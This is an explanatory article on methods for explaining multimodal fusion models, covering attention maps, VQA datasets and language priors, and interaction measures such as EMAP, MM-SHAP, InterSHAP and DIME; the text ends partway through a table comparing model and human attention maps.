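# Explaining multimodal fusion models: attention, counterfactual, scene-graph and knowledge-graph methods and their limits

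## What fusion models are, and why most ways of explaining them come from visual question answering

A multimodal fusion model is a machine-learning model that combines two or more kinds of input, called modalities, to make one prediction. Common modalities are images, text, audio, tables and graphs. A hospital system might combine a chest X-ray with the notes in a patient's record, and a sentiment classifier might combine a voice recording with its transcript. Combining inputs often improves predictions. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) cites clinical models that use imaging, laboratory results and text together and outperform single-input models by 6 to 30%. But combining inputs also makes predictions harder to explain. An explanation has to identify which parts of each input mattered, as it would for a single-input model, and also show how much each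 input contributed and whether the prediction depended on the combination.

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a written question about an image. For example, given a photo of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", it might output "red". An explanation might mark the part of the photo that shows the bus, and almost anyone could look at the mark and judge it.

A fusion model can also predict a person's political party from their posts and their links to other accounts. *Do We Trust What They Say or What They Do?* (Ren, Xiao and Sun, 2024) describes such models, trained on Twitter data, and two politicians whose party a common design got wrong. Ryan Costello, a former Republican congressman, had liked one Democrat's posts 20 times and none of Donald Trump's. The links-only model predicted "Democrat", the text-only model correctly predicted "Republican", and the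 combined model predicted "Democrat". Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, had tweeted praise for a Republican colleague. The links-only model got his party right, but the text-only and combined models got it wrong. Anyone auditing these predictions would want to know which input drove each one, but the explanation can't be marked on a picture because the inputs don't include one.

### How a model combines its inputs

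Researchers classify fusion models by when the modalities are combined, but they do not all use the same names. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) distinguishes three designs. Early fusion joins the features at the input. Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and aggregates their predicted probabilities. Joint fusion gives each modality its own encoder, a network that turns the input into a vector (an embedding), and combines the vectors by concatenation, by addition or through a small neural network before the final prediction. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) also calls this last design early fusion, because it combines features rather than decisions. A paper that reports "early fusion" may therefore mean joining features at the input or combining the vectors from separate encoders.

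Late fusion is the easiest to explain. In its simplest form the output is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{y} = w_1 f_1(x_{\text{image}}) + w_2 f_2(x_{\text{text}}),$$

and each term is one modality's contribution, which anyone with access to the model can read off. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* describes such linear weights as fully interpretable. That holds for the split between the modalities; the two networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ may be as opaque as ever.

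However, a sum of this kind cannot reliably answer the bus question. Suppose one photo shows a red bus and a blue car, and another shows a blue bus and a red car. Let $A$ be what the question adds to the score of "red" over "blue", and $B$ what the photo adds. Getting the bus right in both photos requires $A_{\text{bus}} + B_1 > 0$ and $A_{\text{bus}} + B_2 < 0$. Getting the car right requires $A_{\text{car}} + B_1 < 0$ and $A_{\text{car}} + B_2 > 0$. Adding the two conditions that require a positive number gives $A_{\text{bus}} + A_{\text{car}} + B_1 + B_2 > 0$, but adding the other two gives $A_{\text{bus}} + A_{\text{car}} + B_1 + B_2 < 0$, so no values satisfy all four. The sum lacks cross-modal interaction, the part of a prediction that depends on the inputs together and is not the sum of their separate effects. A model that answers such questions has to mix its inputs before the final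 step, and their contributions can then no longer be read off as two separate terms.

The fusion method also affects what an explanation shows. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) fused brain scans with clinical data in two ways, by concatenation and by cross-attention (a mechanism in which one modality is used to select information from the other), and then computed SHAP values for the clinical variables. SHAP estimates each input's Shapley value, which is its average marginal effect on the output over all orders in which the inputs can be added. The SHAP values differed between the two models for the same patients with the same clinical data. The comparison uses individual example patients, and the difference need not be a fault in SHAP, because two separately trained networks may use the same data differently. An explanation therefore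 applies to one particular model and cannot be treated as a finding about the patient.

### Cross-attention

Attention is the usual mechanism for mixing words with parts of an image. The model first divides the photo into regions and turns every region and every word into a vector. Learned matrices then convert the word vectors into queries $Q$, and the region vectors into keys $K$ and values $V$. The output is

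$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains one score for each word-region pair. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores in a stable range. The softmax function turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model uses those weights to average the region values. If the weight for the word "bus" on the region that contains the bus is 0.7, that region's value makes up 70% of the average. An attention map shows the weights for "bus" as shading over the photo.

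Cross-attention takes its queries from one modality and its keys and values from another, while self-attention takes all three from the same sequence. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), a review of explanation methods for attention-based models, sorts fusion designs partly by this difference. Some models join the words and image regions into one long sequence and apply self-attention to all of it. Others use a single branch of cross-attention, in which, for example, the text queries the image but the image doesn't query the text. LXMERT, a vision-language model used in several explanation studies, has separate encoders for objects and language, followed by an encoder with cross-attention in both directions.

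A map from one of these layers shows less than it seems to. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights in parallel, so drawing a map means choosing a layer and deciding how to merge the heads. Kibria and colleagues found studies that did not report these choices. Each layer also has a skip connection, which passes the layer's input around the attention step. These connections carry a significant share of the information, but raw attention weights leave them out.

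### Graphs with text attached

The party-prediction model takes in a graph: each user is a node, and each follow, like or other interaction is an edge. The standard tool for such data is a graph neural network (GNN), which updates each node's vector by combining it with its neighbours' vectors. Ren and colleagues give the general form of one layer as

$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{A}\,H^{(l-1)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

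Each row of $H^{(l-1)}$ is one user's vector before the update. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ is a rescaled record of who links to whom, and multiplying by it replaces each row with a weighted combination of the rows of that user's neighbours, usually including the user's own row. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. This update is called message passing. One layer brings in information from the accounts a user links to, and a second layer adds information from the accounts those link to.

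In a text-attributed graph, every node carries some text. A language model such as BERT turns each user's posts into a vector, which becomes that user's row in the starting matrix $H^{(0)}$. Earlier systems learned one embedding from the network and another from the text and tied them together during training. Feeding the text vectors into a GNN as node attributes later became popular, and the design that failed on Costello and Whitehouse was of this type. A more recent design, which Agarwal discusses, converts the graph into special tokens and feeds them to a large language model alongside the ordinary words.

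The GNN design is hard to explain because it multiplies links and text together. Without the non-linear function, two layers of message passing compute $\tilde{A}\tilde{A}XW^{(1)}W^{(2)}$, where $X$ is the matrix of text vectors. This product has no separate term for the text or the links, so Ren and colleagues describe the two as "fully-entangled". Costello's final vector contains information from both Costello's own tweets and those of the Democrat whose posts Costello liked. If the Democrat's words pushed the prediction towards "Democrat", one could attribute the effect to the text, because they are words, or to the graph, because they arrived through a like.

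### Faithfulness, plausibility and built-in explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation that much of the literature conflates. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each prediction. The training rewards text that resembles a human reason but doesn't tie that text to the computation behind the prediction. They worry most about settings where somebody acts on the result. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful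 explanation, may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation.

This mistake is easy to make with a fusion model. Agarwal imagines a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a patient's notes. A standard image method applied to the X-ray produces a heatmap over the lungs, and a standard text method applied to the notes highlights the word "cough". A clinician would find both sensible. But the same two explanations could come from a model that properly combines the X-ray with the symptoms, or from one that relies on "cough" alone because the word often accompanies pneumonia in the training data. Agarwal's broader complaint is that most existing methods explain one modality at a time, and so cannot represent an interaction between modalities.

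Asking people to rate explanations does not show which ones are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanation also does not test faithfulness. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to rely on the model when the highlights look reasonable, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model works.

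Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given set of similar inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to do this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still rely on indirect tests that are based on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

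Designers can build explanations into a model, or someone can compute them post-hoc, from the finished model. Kibria and colleagues describe a built-in example, the Concept Transformer, which replaces the usual keys and values in cross-attention with vectors for human-level concepts. The weights on those concepts feed directly into the classification. The best-known post-hoc methods, SHAP and LIME, use only the model's inputs and outputs.

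Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing the claim that a built-in explanation is faithful, just as one would test any other claim. Their example is attention. Researchers had described attention mechanisms as inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on this. It is also unsettled whether attention counts as a built-in explanation. Kibria and colleagues reasonably classify reading attention weights as a post-hoc method because, although the weights are part of the model, somebody has to extract, merge and interpret them after training.

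### Four families of method

Ren and colleagues name four common strategies for explaining fusion models, which the bus photo can illustrate. Attention-based methods show how much weight the model gave to different words and regions of the photo. Counterfactual methods look for a change that would alter the answer, for instance by repainting the bus blue and checking whether the output becomes "blue". Scene-graph methods represent the photo as a graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and trace the answer to particular entries, here the object "bus" with the attribute "red". Knowledge-graph methods trace an answer to facts from outside the photo, which the model needs to answer a question such as "In which city do buses look like this?"

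Dividing the methods by mechanism, as here, is one of several options. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021), in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, include attention-based, counterfactual and graph-based explanation, along with interactive and attribute-based techniques. Rüffer, Mateja and Heinzl (2026), in *Explaining Multimodal AI Predictions*, also use four groups, but they sort methods by what an explanation conveys about the relation between the modalities, and in what form and detail. Their division may be more useful to someone who needs to know whether an X-ray affected a diagnosis, while division by mechanism is better for seeing how a method works and where it fails.

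### Why visual question answering became the testing ground

Ren and colleagues note that most work in the four families concerns images with text, especially VQA. This is largely because of how the task works. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the general task of producing an accurate natural-language answer to a free-form question about an image. They also introduced a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers.

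The task is designed to require both the photo and the question, since neither determines the answer alone, but models turned out to get many answers right from the wording of the question alone. Agrawal and colleagues note that the questions concern different areas of an image, including background details. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) gives examples that require detecting objects, counting them, naming their attributes, classifying a scene and recognising an activity. This variety is useful for studying explanations because researchers can keep the photo fixed and change the question. If a method produces the same heatmap for "What colour is the bus?" and "How many people are waiting?", there is good reason to doubt that the heatmap explains either answer.

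It also helped that many VQA answers are only a few words long or come from a closed list, so a computer can grade them. *Multimodal Intelligence* (2019) describes a common simplification in which the model chooses from a large fixed set of answers, for example 3,000. This turns VQA into classification, with a numerical score for every possible answer. A researcher can then blank out the bus and record how far the score for "red" falls. It is much less obvious which number to measure when a model writes a paragraph.

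The evidence in visual question answering is also easy to see. A reader can check in a second, without training, whether a highlighted region contains a bus. For party prediction, the equivalent would be a list of likes and follows among accounts that most readers have never heard of.

Finally, VQA acquired datasets that contain material for explanations, which few other tasks had. Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, catalogue them, and the fit with the families of method is close:

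| Dataset | Material it supplies beyond images, questions and answers |
| --- | --- |
| VQA-HAT | Maps of human attention for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation examples |
| VQA-X | Written reasons (one for each training example, three for each test or validation example) and visual explanations collected from people |
| Visual Genome | 108,077 images with about 1.5 million relations between objects and 1.6 million attributes |
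| CLEVR | Scene graphs, and a symbolic program for finding the answer, for the training and validation images |
| ScienceQA | Lectures and written explanations for multiple-choice science questions |

Researchers could compare the maps from a new attention method with VQA-HAT, or train a scene-graph method on Visual Genome. According to Kibria and colleagues, the second version of the original VQA dataset paired each question with a positive and a negative image to reduce the bias towards answers that the question's wording suggests. These image pairs are close to ready-made counterfactuals.

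By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, though, most of this material tests whether an explanation is plausible to people, when it should test whether it is faithful to the model. A human attention map records where people looked in order to answer, and a written reason records what a person found convincing, so a method that matches them has shown only that it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, because such labels reflect what people think the model ought to do, and an explanation has to work for wrong answers as well as right ones. Joshi and colleagues add that models and people do not concentrate on the same areas of an image. If a model gets "red" from the advertising on a shop front, a faithful map would mark the shop front and score badly against the human map.

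### How much of the field is still about visual question answering

Reviews of the field give mixed support to Ren and colleagues' remark, partly because the reviews differ in scope. Joshi and colleagues covered only vision and language, so their review's emphasis proves little. Rodis and colleagues' review is broader, and VQA is still its largest heading, with 26 cited works. The next largest, which covers fine-grained image classification and zero-shot learning (recognising categories that had no training examples), has 11. They also give VQA its own table of nine datasets because of the task's popularity, while a second table has twelve entries for seven other tasks combined.

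Kibria and colleagues reviewed 55 publications from January 2020 to January 2024. Work on vision with language, and on language alone, dominated, and attention was the most common basis for explanation. Of the 52 studies whose methods they classify, 18 rely on attention weights and another 8 on composites that build on attention. However, their search covered only attention-based models and required the word "transformer" (the network design built around attention), so a high share for attention was to be expected. Only two studies tested explanations on the VQA datasets, and classification was the most common task. The sample also includes text-only generative models, and nearly a third of the publications split one source of data into several streams rather than fusing different kinds of data, such as a photo and a question.

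*A survey on multimodal explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Metta, Monreale and Rinzivillo, 2026), the largest and most recent count, analysed 155 publications and 54 datasets from 2018 to 2025 and found that healthcare accounted for 48% of the applications. On these figures, the description of the field as mostly VQA fits the origin of the four families better than it fits current research. The shift also matters for method, because checking a heatmap over a lung takes a radiologist, whereas a layperson can check one over a bus. The survey reports that evaluation with human participants remains limited.

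Healthcare is an area of application and VQA is a task, so the two overlap. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Gautam, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) examined nine systems from a 2025 challenge that judged models on their answers to questions about images from endoscopies of the digestive tract, and on their explanations. Systems with better answers did not consistently give more faithful or more complete clinical reasoning. Systems that made the model reason in a set structure and tie its statements to the image behaved more reliably, but the nine systems differed in many other ways, and nobody had tested whether these features were the cause by removing them one at a time.

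## Measuring how much the model uses each input

A heat map ranks the regions of an image against each other, but it does not show whether the image affected the answer. For example, the attention weights for "bus" add up to 1 across the photo even if the model would have output "red" for any photo. Likewise, the heat map over the lungs in Agarwal's pneumonia example could not show whether the model had used the X-ray. It therefore makes sense to measure how much each input mattered before asking which parts of it mattered.

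### Language priors

VQA was an early example of the problem. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions in the original VQA dataset that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, because people wrote the questions while looking at the photos and asked about a clock tower, for example, only when the photo contained one. Researchers call these regularities language priors. A model that received only the question scored 48.2%, while the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which also received the photo, scored 60.4%.

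Goyal and colleagues built the second version of the dataset, VQA v2, to weaken the priors. For each question, they showed a worker the 24 photos most similar to the original and asked the worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photo. A question-only model gives the same answer for both photos in a pair, so it must get one of them wrong. The balancing was incomplete because workers found no suitable photo for 22% of the questions (for example, few photos show a banana that isn't yellow), and in about 9% of cases the new answer matched the old one. Even so, the accuracy of the challenge winner, trained on the original data, fell from 60.4% to 54.2% on the balanced data.

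VQA v2 still had similar priors in its training and test data, so a model could profit from learning them. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that advantage with VQA-CP, short for "changing priors". They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, and put each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. In the version based on the original dataset, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training, and "skiing" is the most common in testing. Every model they tried lost more than 20 points of accuracy:

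| Model | Accuracy on VQA v2 (%) | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Basic model with question and image | 51.6 | 19.7 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| 2016 challenge winner | 59.7 | 36.3 |

On VQA-CP, the basic model with an image did little better than the model without one. But the two columns come from separate training runs, so VQA-CP tests how a type of model learns. Explaining a trained model's prediction requires a measure that works on that model.

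### Blanking one input

The simplest such measure is ablation, which means running the model again with the image blanked out and seeing what changes. This takes one extra run for each input. Early studies compared accuracy with and without the image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) criticise this comparison on two grounds in *MM-SHAP*. If the model misreads the photo and answers wrongly, it will probably also answer wrongly without the photo, so the photo appears not to matter. The comparison also fails when the task is to decide whether a caption fits a photo. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photo of a dog will probably reject it for a blank photo too.

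Accuracy can also reflect the task more than the model. The vision-language model LXMERT scored 72.5% on VQA. Parcalabescu and Frank report that its accuracy fell to 31% without the image and to 8% without the question. Almost any model would show this pattern, because a question that starts with "How many" at least narrows the answer to a number, whereas a photo alone doesn't show what is being asked.

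Tracking the model's score for its own answer avoids the dependence on correct answers. But blanking still cannot separate what the photo contributes alone from what it contributes together with the question.

### EMAP: removing the interaction

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a way to remove the interaction and keep the rest. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), replaces a model's scores with the closest scores that the sum of a text-only model and an image-only model could produce. For a dataset of $N$ pairs, each with a text $t_i$ and an image $v_i$, the new score is

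$$\hat{f}(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k).$$

The additive score for a text and an image is the text's average score over all the images, plus the image's average score over all the texts, minus the overall average, which would otherwise be counted twice. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores come closer to the model's, in squared error over all $N^2$ pairings.

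The two street photos in which the bus and the car swap colours show what EMAP does. A perfect model gives the answer "red" a score of 1 when the question asks about the vehicle that is red in the photo, and 0 otherwise. The average score is then 0.5 for each question, for each photo and overall. EMAP therefore gives all four pairings 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the scores no longer show when "red" is correct.

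On VQA v2, EMAP reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%, so about 30 points depended on interactions between the question and the photo. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4%. Hessel and Lee then tried seven tasks based on social media posts with images, which had not been balanced as VQA v2 had. On six of them, EMAP barely lowered the score. In one Twitter sentiment task, a model that could use interactions between text and image scored 80.9%, against 76.1% for a purely additive one. The better model still scored 80.7% after EMAP, so almost none of its advantage came from cross-modal interaction.

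A model whose performance doesn't drop under EMAP may still contain some interaction between its inputs. EMAP compares final labels, and a sum can reproduce many labels that seem to need a combination. For example, a high threshold on the total of two inputs can reproduce the label "both inputs are positive." EMAP also takes a lot of compute on large datasets because it runs the model on every text with every image, which means 250,000 runs for 500 examples.

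### A Shapley calculation with two inputs

Shapley values divide a single prediction among its inputs. Suppose the model's score for "red" is 0.9 with both the photo and the question, 0.3 with only the photo, 0.6 with only the question and 0.2 with neither. Adding the photo first raises the score by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and adding it after the question raises it by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The photo's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.2. The question adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the photo, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

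The interaction is what the two inputs add together beyond their separate effects:

$$0.9 - 0.3 - 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.2.$$

Each Shapley value includes half of the interaction between the photo and the text. The photo's value of 0.2 is made up of the 0.1 it adds by itself and 0.1 from the interaction. Blanking each input in turn would have given the photo 0.3 and the text 0.6, a total of 0.9, because blanking counts the whole interaction twice, once for each input.

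Blanking instead understates each input's contribution when the inputs repeat each other. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 with either input or both, and 0.2 with neither. Blanking one input then changes nothing, so both appear useless, although their Shapley values are 0.35 each. The interaction is −0.7, so a negative interaction can mean that the inputs overlap.

### MM-SHAP and InterSHAP

MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced, applies the calculation to every word and image patch. It then adds up the sizes of the values in each modality, ignoring their signs. The text share is

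$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}} |\phi_j|},$$

where $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value of one word or patch, and the image share is the remainder. Ignoring signs means that a patch that raises the score by 0.3 and another that lowers it by 0.3 count as 0.6 of image use, though their net effect is zero. The share therefore measures how active an input was, which may differ from how far it moved the answer. An exact calculation would need a run for every subset of words and patches, so MM-SHAP samples about twice as many subsets as there are words and patches. For a typical caption and photo with about 40 of them, that means roughly 80 runs.

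Earlier studies disagreed about whether vision-language models favour text or images. Parcalabescu and Frank found that the answer varied by model and task. On a benchmark of correct and subtly altered captions, the average text share was 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP (which encodes image and text separately and compares the results) and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. LXMERT's text share was 35.5% when it matched ordinary captions to photos and 51.5% when it answered VQA questions.

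MM-SHAP divides the interaction among the inputs instead of reporting it separately. InterSHAP, from *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024), reports the interaction as a share of the model's total behaviour. In the example above, the interaction accounts for 0.2 out of 0.7, or 29%, the photo alone for 14% and the text alone for 57%. With one fixed stand-in for each missing input, two modalities need four runs per example, and each further modality doubles that number.

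Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data with known correct results. It gave an interaction share of 99.7% for a function that needed both inputs and 0% for one that needed only one. It also gave 58% for a neural network trained on data with no pattern to learn, so a high share doesn't mean the interaction is useful. With three and four modalities, the share on data designed to need all of them fell to 89% and 64%. The data and the networks' weaker performance explain some of that fall, but Wenderoth and colleagues could not rule out a fault in the measure, which considers modalities only in pairs.

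Fusion models trained on real data often show little interaction. Wenderoth and colleagues found shares of 0.4% to 1.9% in models that identify cell types from RNA and proteins, and 11% to 12% in models that predict deaths in intensive care. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) introduced a training objective meant to increase interaction and reports that the share rose from 5.8% to 7.3% on a humour-detection dataset and from 1.3% to 2.5% on hospital records. Models like these come close to the weighted sum of a late-fusion design, even if their architecture allows more interaction.

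*MultiSHAP* (2025) computes the interaction between each image patch and each word, so it can show that the word "bus" and the patch containing the bus jointly affected the model's output. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) applies partial information decomposition to multimodal data and models. This method divides information about the answer into a part that both inputs carry, a part unique to each, and a part available only from the two together.

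### DIME: splitting a single prediction

*DIME* ("disentangled multimodal explanations"; Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) connects these measures to heat maps. It uses the EMAP formula to calculate the additive part of a prediction, treats the rest as the joint part, and applies LIME to each. LIME alters pieces of an input at random, records how the score changes, and fits a linear model whose weights show which pieces supported the answer. For a model that takes an image and text, this produces four explanations, one additive and one joint for each input.

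In one example, LXMERT correctly answers "glass" when asked what a table is made of. Ordinary LIME highlights parts of the table and a glass bottle on it, so it is unclear whether the model used the right object. DIME's additive explanation highlights the bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which favour "glass" regardless of the question. Its joint explanation highlights only the table.

On artificial data with a known correct explanation, DIME's explanations correlated with the correct one at 0.95 to 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for LIME's. Lyu and colleagues also asked five people to judge whether LXMERT's answers to 52 questions came from the text, the image, their interaction or a mixture. When people used DIME instead of LIME, their average confidence rose from 2.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they agreed with each other more often. The correct classifications were unknown, so although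 DIME made people's judgments more consistent, those judgments could still be wrong.

DIME can reveal when a model gives a correct answer for the wrong reason. In 8 of 118 VQA examples, the joint explanation highlighted the wrong object, which shared the property in question, such as a white cat when the question was about a dog's white paws. The method requires a lot of computation because it runs the model once on all $N^2$ pairings, then another $N$ times for every altered input that LIME uses. It also needs a continuous score for each answer, and Lyu and colleagues tested it only with two modalities.

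### What stands in for the missing input

All these measures require a replacement for an absent input, and the choice of replacement can change the result even when the model stays the same. Suppose the 0.6 for "text only" came from replacing the photo with a black image, and a grey image gives 0.8 while leaving the other three scores unchanged. The photo's Shapley value then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the text's rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the interaction becomes zero.

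No replacement for a removed input is neutral. Parcalabescu and Frank black out image patches and replace words with a mask token. A model that rarely saw black rectangles in training may respond to them oddly, and that response will be counted as an effect of the missing content. EMAP and DIME use real images from other examples, but this creates pairs that make no sense, such as "What is the woman doing?" with a photo of an empty street. Goyal and colleagues had workers reject such pairs, whereas EMAP averages over them. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), a study of brain-tumour patients, replaces a missing input with the dataset's average embedding and repeats the analysis with shuffled inputs and with zeros. Repeating the measurement with different replacements is a sensible minimum, and a ranking of the inputs that changes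 with the replacement should not go into an explanation.

Current vision-language models can be run with the image left out of the prompt, but they may then base their answers on an imagined one. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) cites work by Asadi and colleagues in which models produced detailed descriptions of images they had not been given.

The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the output. The glioma study measures interaction on the logarithm of a patient's risk, because the exponential that converts it to a risk would add an interaction. If one input doubles a risk of 1, the other triples it, and both together multiply it by six, the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2 on the raw scale but zero on the logarithmic scale. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree if one uses probabilities and the other uses logits.

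Averages over a dataset hide individual cases. InterSHAP's dataset-level score averages the interactions before taking the absolute value, so a model with an interaction of +0.2 on half its examples and −0.2 on the other half would appear to have none. In the cell-type data, interaction's overall share was below 2%, but it was the largest contribution to predictions of the rarest type, which made up 97 of 7,132 cells. Scores for single examples avoid this problem but are noisier. On the artificial function that needed both inputs, they averaged 96.9%, compared with 99.7% for the dataset-level score. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute the gap to errors from masking.

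### How far current models rely on text

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended MM-SHAP to models that generate text. On VQA, the text share was between 85% and 97% in four 7-billion-parameter models. The image share was larger when the models explained their answers than when they answered. The large text share is partly due to the task, because the text includes the question and the instructions, and no model could answer sensibly without them. It therefore does not mean that the models ignored the image.

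Conflict tests give a cleaner comparison. For example, a researcher gives the model a photo of a blue sky and a passage that describes the sky as grey, asks for the sky's colour, and sees which source the model follows. Deng and colleagues concluded from such tests in 2025 that vision-language models have "blind faith in text". *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly found that when a prompt gave the wrong number of objects, models stopped correcting it as the true number in the image increased.

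Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a different account of why text wins. They blurred the photos and replaced words in the passages by varying amounts, for 2,765 conflicting examples and four open-weight models. They then fitted the rule

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0,$$

where $s$ is how strongly the model prefers the text's answer, as log-odds. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the passage and the photo, which Barua and colleagues measured by giving the model one source at a time. $\pi_0$ is its preference with neither, and the weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ show how much it counts each source. The rule explained 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences, including for combinations of blur and noise that had played no part in the fitting.

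With clean inputs, the passage supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the photo, probably because the passage states its answer outright while the model has to interpret the photo. Two of the models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave more weight to visual evidence than to text. On one set of street scenes and similar photos, Qwen3.5 gave text about two-thirds of the weight it gave vision, but still followed the text because the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong. A model can therefore follow the text without being biased towards it, so a measure that reports only which source the model followed cannot show whether it is biased.

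Adding an interaction between the passage and the photo barely improved the fit. This is consistent with the bus example. The model could answer the question from either source, but it still had to combine the question with the photo to get any evidence from the photo.

Other results from 2026 suggest that no single figure describes a model's reliance on text. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) made one of the conflicting sources less reliable and measured how far models moved away from it. With arithmetic problems, five of six open-weight models reacted more strongly to degraded text. With charts and written reports, all six reacted more strongly to a degraded chart, and GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) points out that if the prompt always presents the sources in the same order, their position may explain part of the apparent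 reliance on text, so conflict tests should also swap the order.

Javadov and colleagues went back to removing one input, using ten models that included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They compared each answer with the model's own answer to the full input, rather than with the correct answer. They found that models' own accounts of which input they needed were often wrong. When models named a film's genres from its poster and plot summary, neither input alone reproduced the answer to the full input in 38% of cases, and only the text did in 25.5%. The study also used network-flow problems that gave the same information as a picture and as text. Either version alone should have been enough, but the cases where each version reproduced the answer on its own made up only 54.6% of the total.

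## Using attention to find the words and image regions that mattered

Once a measurement shows that a model used the photo, one can ask which regions of the photo and which words of the question affected the answer. Attention weights are readily available because the model computes them anyway, but each weight measures only how much of a region's value vector went into one average at one layer. Later steps can amplify that contribution, cancel it or leave it unused.

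### Maps from early VQA models

The Stacked Attention Network, an early VQA model, turned the question into a vector, compared it with the features of each cell in a grid over the photo, and gave each cell a weight. The weighted average of the cells helped determine the answer. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network produced three maps of weights over the photo for each question: one from the individual words, one from phrases and one from the whole question. Training rewarded both networks only for correct answers, not for weighting particular regions. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, therefore call it "simply fortuitous" that some of the maps make sense to people.

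Das and colleagues compared models' attention maps with human ones. They showed people a blurred photo and a question, and had them sharpen the parts they needed by rubbing them with the mouse. At first, people often stopped too soon. Someone counting players might sharpen two and miss a third. Showing people the correct answer in advance fixed this. A second group then answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened photos, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened parts contained nearly everything needed to answer.

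Das and colleagues compared each pair of maps by reducing both to a 14 × 14 grid, ranking the cells by weight and correlating the rankings. They included a general saliency model, which never receives the question and predicts where people look when viewing a photo freely.

| Map compared with a person's map | Rank correlation, all examples | Rank correlation, centre bias removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
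| Stacked Attention Network | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, from words | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, from phrases | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, from the whole question | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| General saliency model | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Another person | 0.62 | not reported |

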